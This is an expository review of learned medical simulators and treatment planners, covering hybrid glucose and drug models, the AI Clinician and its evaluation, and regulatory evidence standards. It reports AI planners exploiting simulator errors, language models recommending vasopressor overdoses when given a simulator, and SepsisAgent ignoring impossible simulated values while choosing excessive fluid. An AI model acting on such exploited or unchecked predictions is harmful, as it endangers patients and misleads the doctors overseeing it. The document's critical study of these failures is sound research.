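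On 74 people outside the training data, the average error at four hours was 39.28 mg/dL, against about 68 for the equations alone. The average forecast was 10.62 mg/dL too low, compared with 24.51 for a network that fed its own predictions back in as inputs. The equations run forward with no future meals or boluses, so in this form the program cannot compare one bolus with another, which is a serious gap for treatment planning.

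The "hybrid" component of Liu and colleagues' pharmacokinetic framework contains less physiology than its name suggests. A network learns the entire rate of change of the drug concentration from the drug's molecular structure and the species, so nothing enforces mass balance. The researchers trained this network on simulated rats and dogs given 50 hypothetical drugs and used it to predict human concentrations, with a mean squared error of 0.506. A separate forecasting network, which was given the first 10% of each concentration curve, had an error of 7.80.

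These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. The simulated clearance followed a power law of body weight, with an exponent of 0.75. This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the rat and dog values should be enough to predict the human one almost exactly. Liu and colleagues did not report how accurate this standard calculation was.

Hybrids take a lot of work to build, because someone has to write the equations and the program has to fit their parameters to each patient. Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference*, note that traditional fitting starts from scratch for each patient and is slow. They instead train a network once on simulated patients, and it then estimates a new patient's parameters quickly. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable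 Programming* (2026) points out that training the equations and network together also requires a differentiable mechanistic model, one that lets the program calculate how each output changes with each parameter. Tran and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the equations only as a source of inputs.

Hybrid models are worth the effort when data are scarce and researchers understand the mechanism well, as with glucose or drug clearance. Fan and colleagues caution that mechanistic constraints make simulations more plausible but do not resolve unmeasured confounding or gaps in the mechanism.

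### Matching the method to the rule

One simulator can use several of these methods, because different rules call for different treatment.

| Rule | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation is at most 100% | Bounded output variable | The limit is physical |
| pH agrees with bicarbonate and pCO₂ | Calculate pH from the other two | Projection would have to choose which value to change |
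| The body gains no drug without a source | Mass-balance equation with a learned removal rate | The rate varies between patients, but the balance does not |
| A drug has its usual direction of effect | Projection of the effect, or training on rankings | The size is unknown, and exceptions need their own rules |
| A disease progresses at its usual speed | Penalty on averages over many rollouts | Unusual patients must remain possible |
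| Drug exposure stays below a toxic level | Action gate on the dose | A real patient can exceed the level |
| Values stay in the survivable range | Alarm, with a separate model of death | Patients who leave the range may die |

### When a limit keeps the patient alive

Restricting simulated values to a survivable range can remove deaths from the simulation. Many glucose sensors report only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the range that Tran and colleagues use for their data, so a developer might clip simulated glucose to those limits. In an invented example, a patient is mistakenly given a large overdose of insulin that nobody notices. Glucose falls by 30 mg/dL an hour until it reaches 10, and stays there. Each hour below 20 mg/dL carries a 20% risk of death, but a simulation that clips glucose at 40 never exposes the patient to that risk.

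| Hour | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose without the limit (mg/dL) | 130 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Patients still alive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Glucose with the limit (mg/dL) | 130 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Patients still alive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After nine hours, two-thirds of the patients should be dead. With the limit, glucose never drops below 20, so the simulator never applies the risk of death, and every patient recovers when the insulin wears off. The simulator would also predict the same lowest glucose for this overdose as for a much smaller one that takes glucose to 39, so its predictions would not show that the larger dose is far more dangerous.

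Even without the clip, a model trained on sensor readings may level off near a glucose of 40. The sensor reports anything lower as 40 or "low", so the training data contain no lower values. To correct this, the developers would need blood samples from patients with severe hypoglycaemia, or equations that continue below the sensor's range.

The simulator should let glucose fall as far as physically possible and predict death separately, from the glucose level and how long it lasts. To test this, an auditor can simulate emergencies that are usually fatal without treatment, such as a cardiac arrest or a massive overdose, and check that most of the simulated patients die. The auditor should also compare simulated and real death rates among the sickest patients. Other problems, such as the over-smoothing found in earlier audits, can also cause too few deaths, so it helps to repeat the test with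 the limits switched off.

### Wrong and outdated rules

A wrong rule does more damage when it is built into a simulator than when it is used in a checker. A checker with a wrong rule raises false alarms, which someone can investigate, but a simulator leaves out the patients whose simulated courses would have shown that the rule was wrong.

Xu and colleagues reversed some of their sign rules to measure how much incorrect rules worsen the forecasts. They tested each version of the model on drug doses that differed from those in training, and scored it by how much it reduced the forecasting error compared with repeating the last measurement.

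| Sign rules in the model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| All 70 correct | 19.8% |
| A quarter reversed | 12.1% |
| No rules | 5.3% |
| Half reversed | 2.4% |
| Directions estimated from hospital records | 0.5% |
| All reversed | −5.8% |

Using a mostly correct list of rules was still much better than using none, but using a list with half its rules wrong was worse. The directions estimated from hospital records agreed with pharmacology for only 48% of the pairs, no better than chance, so confounded records cannot supply the rules needed to correct them. When the correct signs were combined with limits on effect sizes, the improvement fell to 9.3%. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of their rankings. Giving the rankings some weight still helped in every case, but a high weight could make the results worse when many rankings were wrong.

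Rules can also become outdated. Zou and colleagues simplified the UVA/PADOVA equations by leaving out the loss of glucose through the kidneys, because it normally happens only when glucose is very high, which is uncommon in people with insulin pumps. This is sensible for most of the people they studied, but SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drugs, make the kidneys excrete glucose even at ordinary levels. The simplified equations therefore omit the main effect of these drugs.

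Replaying real patients' records is a practical way to find rules that make some forecasts worse. For each forecast that a rule changes, the program stores the original and corrected values, then checks which was closer to the later measurement. Suppose a rule changes 400 potassium forecasts and improves 320 of them. If 50 of the other 80 come from patients on dialysis, the rule needs an exception for dialysis. Splitting the results by year can reveal a rule that worked until hospitals adopted a new drug or machine.

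The replay covers only treatments that patients received, and ADMIT's lowest forecasting error came with a wrong clearance rate. Developers therefore also need cases from a trial or trusted simulator in which they know the effect of changing a dose. For each rule, they should record the source, the units, the patients it applies to and the date of the last check, and repeat the tests when any of these change.

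## Choosing treatments from simulated outcomes

A treatment planner simulates several treatments and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This makes model errors more dangerous, because the planner is more likely to choose a treatment if the model overestimates how well it will work.

### How MeWM plans treatment for liver cancer

MeWM plans transarterial chemoembolisation (TACE), in which doctors inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds a liver tumour and then block the artery. *Medical World Model*, the paper that introduced the system (not the perspective article of the same name), describes a loop with four steps:

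1. OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at the patient's CT scan and lists drugs and blocking materials that might help. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, removes options that break clinical rules, such as two platinum-based drugs at once.
2. A diffusion model generates several scans of the tumour as it might look after each candidate treatment.
3. One network outlines the tumour in each simulated scan. Another compares the scan with the original and gives a survival risk score.
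4. The program adds the drug with the lowest average risk to the plan. It builds several plans in parallel and replaces the worst with a copy of the best. It then chooses blocking materials in the same way and returns the plan with the lowest risk.

The developers used 338 pairs of scans from before and after treatment and kept about a tenth for testing. They also used 78 public cases from a Texas cancer centre and kept about a fifth of those for testing. The F1 score measures how well the recommended drugs and materials matched those the patient had received.

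| Who chose the treatment | F1, developers' data | F1, public data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (a medical language model) | 40.1 | 52.6 |
| MeWM | 52.4 | 64.1 |
| Doctors with the CT scan | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| Doctors with the CT scan and MeWM's recommendation | 61.5 | 80.0 |

These scores measure agreement with doctors' past choices, not benefit to patients. The preprint of *Medical World Model* lists two patients who received the same three drugs and the same blocking material. One died after 4.7 months, and the other was alive at last contact after 90.9 months. The F1 score counts that treatment as correct for both, and it would fall if MeWM chose a better treatment than the doctors did.

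Three radiologists tried to tell real scans from MeWM's simulated ones. They recognised 71% to 79% of the simulations and mistook the rest for real, which happened less often with rival generators. The developers did not test the simulated biology, including whether the tumours shrank by the right amount and whether changing the drug changed the tumour as it would in a patient.

Part of the training could create false differences between drugs. It pushes apart the simulated scans of the same patient under different drug combinations, so that the model learns to distinguish them. If two drugs work equally well, the simulator may still show different results, and the planner will select the drug with the better simulated result.

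### How SepsisAgent chooses doses

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* introduced SepsisAgent in May 2026. SepsisAgent is a small language model that chooses fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Each treatment has five dose levels, which gives 25 options. Before prescribing, the model can request simulations of up to three options at a time, evaluate the predicted states, and request more.

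The simulator is a recurrent network built from 20,092 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, and it tracks 42 variables. The researchers trained the language model first on examples of clinical reasoning, then on examples of how to use the simulator, and finally by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The reward favoured survival, falling lactate and organ recovery, and penalised breaches of sepsis guidelines.

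The researchers also gave the simulator to three general language models that lacked this training. The table shows how often each model recommended an extreme overdose, which they defined as a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose mean arterial pressure already exceeded 95 mmHg.

| Model | Alone | With the simulator | With the simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |
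| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |

All three models overdosed patients slightly more often with the simulator than without it. The researchers attribute this to the models choosing treatments for immediate improvements, such as a quick rise in blood pressure, without accounting for later risks. In a separate sample of 241 patients reviewed by four emergency-medicine experts, the models with simulator access overdosed 7% to 10% of patients. SepsisAgent overdosed 0.8%, so learning to use the simulator made a large difference.

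The simulator's tests measured how well it predicted the next state, ventilation and death, but not whether changing a dose had the right effect. A published example suggests that this omission matters. In it, SepsisAgent compared three amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor, for a 76-year-old man with a mean pressure of 70 mmHg, a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L and a platelet count of 151.

| Predicted after four hours | Low fluid | Medium fluid | Very high fluid |
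|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (mmHg) | 70 | 81 | 83 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Urine (mL) | 56 | 1,719 | 679 |
| Platelets (thousand per µL) | 59 | 220 | 181 |

Much of the difference between the columns is probably error, because a small amount of fluid does not remove 60% of a patient's platelets in four hours, and a medium amount does not raise them by nearly half. SepsisAgent still chose the very high dose because it had the best simulated lactate and blood pressure.

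The next simulated state contained an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7 U/L. It also gave a pH of 7.4, although its bicarbonate of 22.1 mmol/L and pCO₂ of 26.4 mmHg imply a pH of 7.55. SepsisAgent's output mentioned neither problem. At hour 48, SepsisAgent again chose a very high fluid dose for a patient who was not in shock. In a real patient, that much fluid can collect in the lungs. It also did not identify kidney injury, although creatinine had risen from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL, which meets the usual definition.

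### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one month of survival. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the highest. The highest of ten such errors has an average of

∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx = 1.54,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x. The winner therefore looks 1.54 months better than it is. Comparing more plans makes this worse.

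| Plans compared | 2 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement (months) | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Planning is still useful when the plans' true benefits differ. If the true benefits of ten plans and the errors in their simulated scores each have a standard deviation of one month, the highest-scoring plan scores on average 2.18 months above a typical plan, and half of that lead is real benefit.

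Simulating each plan more times reduces only random error. If all the error came from chance differences between rollouts, averaging 100 times as many would reduce the overstatement from 1.54 to 0.15 months. But if the model has learned something wrong about a drug, the same mistake affects every rollout. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a study of world models that generate video, likewise notes that more rollouts per option reduce the variance of the option's score but not the bias.

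How much a planner exploits such mistakes varies between systems. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With a standard planner, longer planning raised the model's confidence while the plan got worse.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found a milder problem. Every planner was too optimistic, but a more powerful optimiser did not clearly exploit the model more than random sampling did. Neither study involved patients.

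Theory suggests that no imperfect simulator is completely safe from this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of plans in the wrong order. It proves that when the set of possible plans is large enough, any model that distinguishes between plans is exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly. An exploitable model has at least one wrongly ordered pair, but the planner may not choose from it.

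### A false remission under one drug

Suppose each of the ten plans uses a different drug, and the simulation of drug J has a fault. In 2% of its rollouts, the tumour disappears for no reason and the simulated patient lives 100 months longer, which adds two months to drug J's average survival. The scores still have a random error of one month.

| True effect of drug J | False remissions | Chance that the planner picks drug J |
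|---|---|---|
| Same as the other nine | None | 10% |
| Same as the other nine | 2% of rollouts | 67% |
| One month worse | None | 1.5% |
| One month worse | 2% of rollouts | 34% |
| One month worse, with so many rollouts that random error disappears | 2% of rollouts | 100% |

The last row shows that running more rollouts can make the choice of drug worse. The extra rollouts remove the random error that sometimes ranked a better drug first, but not the false advantage of drug J.

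A check of single trajectories would probably miss this fault, so an auditor would need to compare each drug's remission rate with real data. Ranking the drugs by median survival would almost remove the effect, but it would also hide the deaths from a drug that kills 2% of patients. A simulator that wrongly keeps overdosed patients alive would mislead the planner similarly.

### From one-step error to error in a plan's value

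A mathematical bound shows how much damage small errors can do. Suppose a plan lasts H steps, and its value is the patient's chance of surviving to the end. Let ε be the largest one-step error, so that in every state and under every treatment, the simulated probability of any event is within ε of the true one. At each step the simulated course then departs from the real one with a probability of at most ε, which gives

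|true value − simulated value| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

With an error of 0.02 at each of 12 four-hour steps, the simulated chance of survival could be wrong by up to 21.5 percentage points. The chosen plan could be up to 43 points worse than the best one, because the simulator might overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best. The plan could last at most two steps if this possible loss had to stay below ten points.

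If the plan earns a reward at every step, such as time without shock, the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The usual version, called the simulation lemma, is

|true value − simulated value| ≤ γ × ε × Rmax / (1 − γ)².

Here each reward lies between 0 and Rmax, and each further step into the future multiplies its weight by γ, a number below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the possible error grows with the square of this horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter bound on this error, which cannot be improved without extra assumptions.

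The bounds assume that the state contains everything relevant to the patient's future and the reward is correct. ε must also hold for every state and treatment, including treatments that hardly anyone received, and the average error on ordinary test patients does not provide such an ε. The survey describes a second version of the bounds that uses the model's error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the plan departs from the treatments in those data.

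These are worst cases. *EHRWorld* found that errors build up in practice, but the body's feedback can also correct them. The bound is therefore more useful as a warning about long plans than as an estimate of the error.

In *CaMeWM*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) give a similar bound for another TACE planner. The error in predicted survival, as a fraction of the three-year period they study, is at most the sum of the errors in the predicted tumour response, the simulated scan and the survival model. They acknowledge that they cannot determine the size of any of these three errors from their patient data.

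### When a rollout shows the effect of a plan

A rollout can obey every physiological rule and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. Fan and colleagues explain the conditions through the *g-formula*, an equation from causal inference. For a plan that gives treatment a₀ and then a₁,

P(survival if treated with a₀, then a₁) = sum over s₁ of p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(survival | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁).

The left side is what the doctor wants to know. The right side contains only quantities that a model can learn from records, and running many rollouts approximates the sum. The two sides are equal only if three conditions hold:

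- The treatment in the plan is the same as the one in the records. "High fluid" is a poor label if it covers very different volumes.
- At each decision, the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. In other words, there is no unmeasured confounding.
- Enough patients with a similar history received each treatment in the plan.

The model must also have learned the probabilities accurately.

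Gao and colleagues argue that a planner such as MeWM can fail the second condition, because tumour burden and liver function affect both the choice of TACE drugs and survival. If doctors give a strong regimen mainly to patients with good liver function, that regimen can seem to improve survival even if a milder one works equally well. A model without data on liver function would recommend the strong regimen to everyone, even if every tumour it simulated looked realistic.

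The third condition quickly fails as plans get longer. If doctors choose the planned dose for half of their patients at each of 12 steps, only one patient in 4,096 receives the whole plan. That would be about five of the 20,092 stays in SepsisAgent's dataset. A model can combine information from patients who received different parts of the plan, but its estimates then depend more heavily on its assumptions.

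### The AI Clinician and its critics

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an early system that learned fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. It used the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Every four hours, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested doses.

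The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's advice. Some readers took this as proof of benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concluded that such dosing far exceeds what clinicians can learn in a lifetime.

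That conclusion does not follow, because patients with mild sepsis tend to receive ordinary doses and survive, while those in deep shock receive extreme doses and often die. If a useless program recommended an ordinary dose to everyone, survival would therefore also be highest among the patients who happened to receive that dose.

The developers also estimated that the AI Clinician's choices had a higher value than the doctors'. They used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from old records how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. A common method gives each patient the weight

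w = product over all steps of P(program chooses the recorded dose) / P(doctors choose that dose).

These estimates give the most weight to patients who happened to receive the doses the program would have chosen, and little or no weight to most others. Fan and colleagues report that later critics found such estimates sensitive to how researchers define the state and the reward, how they model the doctors' choices, and how many patients effectively count. The critics questioned whether the reported gains reflected better treatment.

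The SepsisAgent researchers later scored the AI Clinician in three ways on 725 test patients. Higher values are better.

| Method | Doctors | AI Clinician | SepsisAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust (combines weights with a model of outcomes) | 5.06 | 5.98 | 10.01 |
| Weights for the whole stay | 5.27 | 9.94 | 11.14 |
| Weights for each decision | 10.82 | 9.88 | 23.40 |

The AI Clinician scored 18% better, 89% better or 9% worse than doctors, depending on which of three evaluation methods was used. SepsisAgent scored better than doctors on all three, which is more encouraging, but the methods are reliable only if the record includes the doctors' reasons for each dose. The AI Clinician also recommended an extreme overdose in 2.34% of decisions, compared with 0.19% for doctors.

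In 2022, Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the AI Clinician against them in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Other researchers studied how its advice affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. Fan and colleagues describe an early "sepsis world model" that could train a treatment policy, although nobody could verify the policy inside the simulator. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

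### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon with re-planning | Errors that build up over long rollouts | Harm that appears after the horizon |
| Penalty for uncertainty | Choosing a plan on which models disagree | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Staying near observed practice | Treatments with almost no comparable patients | Confounding among common treatments |
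| Dose limits | Doses above the limit, whatever the simulator predicts | A poor choice within the limit |
| Abstention | Recommendations when the evidence cannot separate the plans | Confident mistakes |
| Clinician choice | Advice that a doctor recognises as dangerous | Plausible advice that is wrong |

With re-planning, the program simulates several steps, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that frequent feedback corrects the model's drift.

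But planning only a short way ahead can also lead to worse choices. In the robot experiments of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner without feedback succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. Adding feedback to the short rollouts helped only a little. In sepsis, a planner that looks only four hours ahead may favor extra fluid because it raises blood pressure, and miss later lung damage. A short rollout therefore needs a separate estimate of long-term outcomes, which can also be wrong.

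**Uncertainty penalties.** A common approach is to train several models and score each plan as

average predicted benefit − λ × disagreement between the models,

where λ sets how cautious the planner is. This would help with drug J if only one of five models produced the false remissions. It fails when all the models learned the same mistake from the same records. Lyu and colleagues' two very different models, for example, both predicted that norepinephrine would make a recovery in blood pressure less likely.

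The penalty must also account for possible errors in the model. CaMeWM simulates eight futures for each treatment and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from their average survival. This penalty allows for chance differences between runs, but it would shrink towards zero with more runs even if the model were wrong.

CaMeWM also stays near observed practice by not simulating treatments that doctors would have chosen less than 5% of the time for similar patients. With 79 patients and two possible regimens, Gao and colleagues estimated that the planner's choices would add 9.6 weeks of survival over three years. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 18.1 weeks, so the true gain could be close to zero. The estimate also assumes no unmeasured confounding, and the 5% figure comes from a model.

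In robotics, *Back on Track* (2026) reports that searching near known actions reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. In autonomous driving, *SAFER* (2026) reports that keeping a planner where its model is reliable means missing improvements outside the data. That tradeoff is usually sensible in medicine, where unfamiliar treatments should be tested in a trial.

The three general language models in the SepsisAgent study overdosed 44% to 86% less often when they received sepsis guidelines as well as the simulator. This is direct evidence from a medical planner that clinical rules help. However, the guidelines set a blood pressure target of 65 mmHg rather than higher, and the test counted high vasopressor doses given when pressure was above 95 mmHg, so it partly measured whether the models followed instructions.

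A limit on the dose, unlike a limit on predicted toxicity, works even if the simulator is wrong. Fan and colleagues describe planners that require the probability of excessive toxicity to stay below a chosen level, and they warn that this guarantee is only as reliable as the model that calculates the probability. Dose limits should therefore come first, with predicted toxicity as an additional check. Some patients need unusual doses, so doctors must be able to override the dose limit.

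Fan and colleagues consider it essential that a planner can abstain when it is too uncertain. SepsisAgent cannot do this because its only two tools are simulation and prescription. A planner could abstain when the leading plan's advantage is small compared with the error in the scores. If two plans' scores each have an independent error of one month, a difference of up to about 2.8 months could be due to chance. A planner should also abstain when a simulation breaks a hard rule, as happened when the liver enzyme level became negative. The MeWM and SepsisAgent studies did not test abstention, so the number of bad choices it would prevent is unknown.

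**Clinician choice.** MeWM's recommendations brought doctors' choices closer to the treatments in the records, but this does not show that they could spot a bad recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more relevant experiment, in which doctors received AI advice, some of it unsafe, while treating six simulated sepsis patients. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so they can usually recognise advice designed to be clearly unsafe.

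Subtle errors are harder to catch. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes disagree with doctors. They then have to work out whether unusual advice is an improvement or a mistake. A realistic simulated scan could make that harder, because it makes a wrong prediction look like evidence. Doctors should at least see the competing plans, the uncertainty and any physiological rules that the rollouts broke.

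### Harm to patients

The evaluations of MeWM, SepsisAgent, CaMeWM and the AI Clinician described here used past records or simulated patients. No patient received treatment based on a simulated plan, so the evaluations could not have documented harm to patients. Evidence of harm in practice would have to come from clinical trials or hospital incident reports.

These studies document dangerous advice, such as high vasopressor doses for patients whose blood pressure was already high. Prendin and colleagues' faulty glucose network never recommended extra insulin in replays where it would have helped. Following such advice would presumably injure some patients, because doctors already know that excessive vasopressors and untreated high glucose can cause harm.

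The inference is much weaker when the advice differs only somewhat from usual care. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than usual. Following that advice could have helped patients, harmed them or made no difference, and it is impossible to tell which from the records used to train the system.

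## Deciding whether a simulator is fit to inform care

The evidence a simulator needs depends on what its developer says it can do. If it forecasts tonight's blood pressure under the current treatment, doctors can check the forecast in the morning. If it predicts that another drug would work better, nobody can check the prediction on the same patient, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

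### Capability and evidence

In July 2026, Fan and colleagues counted 14 studies as medical world models out of 1,455 records. The count is approximate because the screening was partly automated and not exhaustive. All 14 studies tested a learned model of how a medical state changes over time, and more than half were available as preprints. Across the wider field, most of the evidence was retrospective, confined to one task or preclinical.

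Fan and colleagues use the four capability levels proposed by Qazi and colleagues and specify the minimum evidence needed for each. Every level also requires the evidence for the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer claims | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The patient will develop this way under usual care | EyeWorld (eye disease) | Tests on later patients and other hospitals; calibrated uncertainty |
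| L2 | The patient will develop this way under a given treatment | EHRWorld, Brain-WM | Forecasts that change correctly when the treatment changes; exact definitions of each treatment |
| L3 | One treatment would work better than another | MeWM, CLARITY, CaMeWM | A comparison defined in advance; enough similar patients on each treatment; agreement with randomised trials |
| L4 | Following the simulator's plan is safe and improves outcomes | SepsisAgent | A documented safety argument; prospective studies in stages; monitoring after release |

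The levels describe what the software does, not how well anyone has tested it. SepsisAgent is at the top level, but its evidence comes from old records and simulations. An L1 forecaster can have much better evidence for its own purpose. Delphi-2M, for example, was tested on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing the parameters it had learned from British data.

### Evidence for a forecast

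Tests at other hospitals matter because a model can learn the practices of the hospital that supplied its data. Fan and colleagues describe a commercial sepsis alert that many hospitals had already adopted when outside researchers tested it. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

A simulator can also lose its advantage over simpler methods when it is tested on data from other hospitals. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond static risk scores*, trained a simulator of surgical patients on MIMIC-IV and tested it on 18,500 patients from a multi-hospital database. On MIMIC-IV it ranked patients by their risk of death better than XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method (AUROC 0.918 against 0.901). On the outside data it lost that lead, scoring 0.866 against XGBoost's 0.872. The two databases defined the outcome differently,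 which may explain why both scores fell.

A simulator's uncertainty estimates also have to be accurate for the whole trajectory. Suppose its 80% interval for blood pressure contains the real value 80% of the time at each of 12 hours. If the errors were independent, a patient's whole course would stay inside the intervals only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Real errors are correlated, so the figure would be higher, but a doctor who read the intervals as an 80% range for the whole 12 hours would still be too confident.

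*Conformal prediction* can correct this, using patients who were not in the training data. For each of them, the program calculates

score = the largest value, over all hours, of |real − predicted| / predicted standard deviation.

With 999 such patients, it takes the 900th smallest score, q, and draws the band q standard deviations above and below the forecast at every hour. The whole course should then stay inside the band for at least 90% of new patients, as long as they come from the same population. The 90% is an average across patients, so the band could hold for 95% of stable patients and only 60% of those in shock. It also applies only to the treatments that doctors actually gave.

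A model's own estimate of its uncertainty needs checking too. In one study that Fan and colleagues cite, hiding half of the measurements sharply increased the forecasting error, yet the model's estimated uncertainty fell.

### Evidence for comparing treatments

A model that forecasts accurately can still get treatment effects backwards, as the glucose models showed. Fan and colleagues describe tests on eight datasets, five of which had known directions of effect. On four of those five, the models with the lowest forecasting error got the direction right no more often than chance.

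A recommended method for comparing treatments is *target-trial emulation*. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, when follow-up would start and what each group would receive. They then select and analyse existing patient records as if the data came from that trial. This prevents some common mistakes, such as counting only patients who survived long enough to receive a drug, but it can't remove confounding by unrecorded factors.

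Agreement with a real trial is stronger evidence. HealthFormer predicted how individual participants' blood markers would change over six months in a nutrition trial that its developers had kept out of the training data. Agreement with doctors is much weaker evidence. In 76.2% of cases, the surgical simulator's suggestions matched clinical decisions that had been followed by good outcomes, but its developers state that this "does not estimate clinical benefit". As with the AI Clinician, a program that always suggested ordinary care could also score well.

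### Silent running and prospective trials

The next step is silent running, in which the simulator receives live hospital data but the clinicians caring for the patients do not see its output. This can reveal laboratory results that arrive hours late, monitors that send the wrong units, and information that was in the training database but is not available at the bedside. In one study described by Fan and colleagues, recording later diagnoses as if doctors had known them at admission substantially inflated a model's measured performance. The model lost accuracy when it received only what was known at the time.

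Running the simulator silently can't show whether its advice helps, because nobody follows it. The next step is a small supervised study in which doctors see the output and researchers record unsafe suggestions, overrides and extra work. A randomised trial makes sense only after that. It should usually randomise whole intensive-care units, because a doctor who learns something from the simulator with one patient may apply it to another in the control group.

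Such trials have to be large. To detect a fall in deaths from 30% to 27% with 80% power, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550 patients,

and more if whole units are randomised. Few medical AI systems of any kind have reached this stage. Fan and colleagues cite a review that found 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools, none of which met every item in the reporting guideline for such trials.

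Some medical world models have passed smaller prospective tests, mostly in tasks where a mistake does little harm. One that guides an ultrasound probe found the right view of the neck artery in 83% of attempts on volunteers, close to its 86% on recorded scans.

### The diabetes simulator that regulators accepted

The best precedent is the UVA/PADOVA simulator of type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of the algorithms that control artificial pancreases. These algorithms automatically adjust an insulin pump based on glucose readings. Developers could test an algorithm on virtual patients and then apply to start human studies.

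*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used the 2008 version to test a controller on 300 virtual patients. That version had 13 differential equations and 26 parameters that varied between patients. The researchers sampled the parameters jointly, which helps to avoid combinations that no real patient would have.

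The explicit equations helped because each one describes a process that researchers can measure separately, such as the absorption of insulin from under the skin. They also ensure that insulin lowers blood glucose in the simulation, an effect that learned models often get backwards. Getting this direction right matters most when a new algorithm gives doses that no patient in the records received.

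The FDA did not accept the simulator as a replacement for human trials, as a way to choose an individual patient's dose, or as a model of other diseases. The accepted version also left out glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A later version added it and improved the simulation of low glucose, the main danger of too much insulin. An acceptance should therefore name the version as well as the purpose.

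### American rules

The standard method for judging medical simulations comes from *V&V 40*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 2018. The developer first states the question and exactly how the model will help answer it. The developer then rates the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. A sepsis simulator that a doctor consults alongside other evidence has less influence than one that sets the dose on its own. A higher model risk requires more rigorous testing.

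The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on this standard, but it applies only to models based on physical or physiological equations. Most medical world models are therefore outside its scope. In a 2024 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff recommended assessing a hybrid model's equations and its learned part separately as far as possible. The combined output also needs testing, because the learned part's correction can undo what the equations guarantee.

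For the learned part of a simulator, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers training data, performance in different groups of patients and monitoring after release. Fan and colleagues note that most AI-enabled devices the FDA has cleared had been evaluated only retrospectively when their makers applied for clearance.

A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Exempt software must not analyse medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a tumour simulator such as MeWM does not qualify. Doctors must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).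 A sepsis simulator would probably fail this condition, since no doctor can review hundreds of rollouts from a neural network during an emergency.

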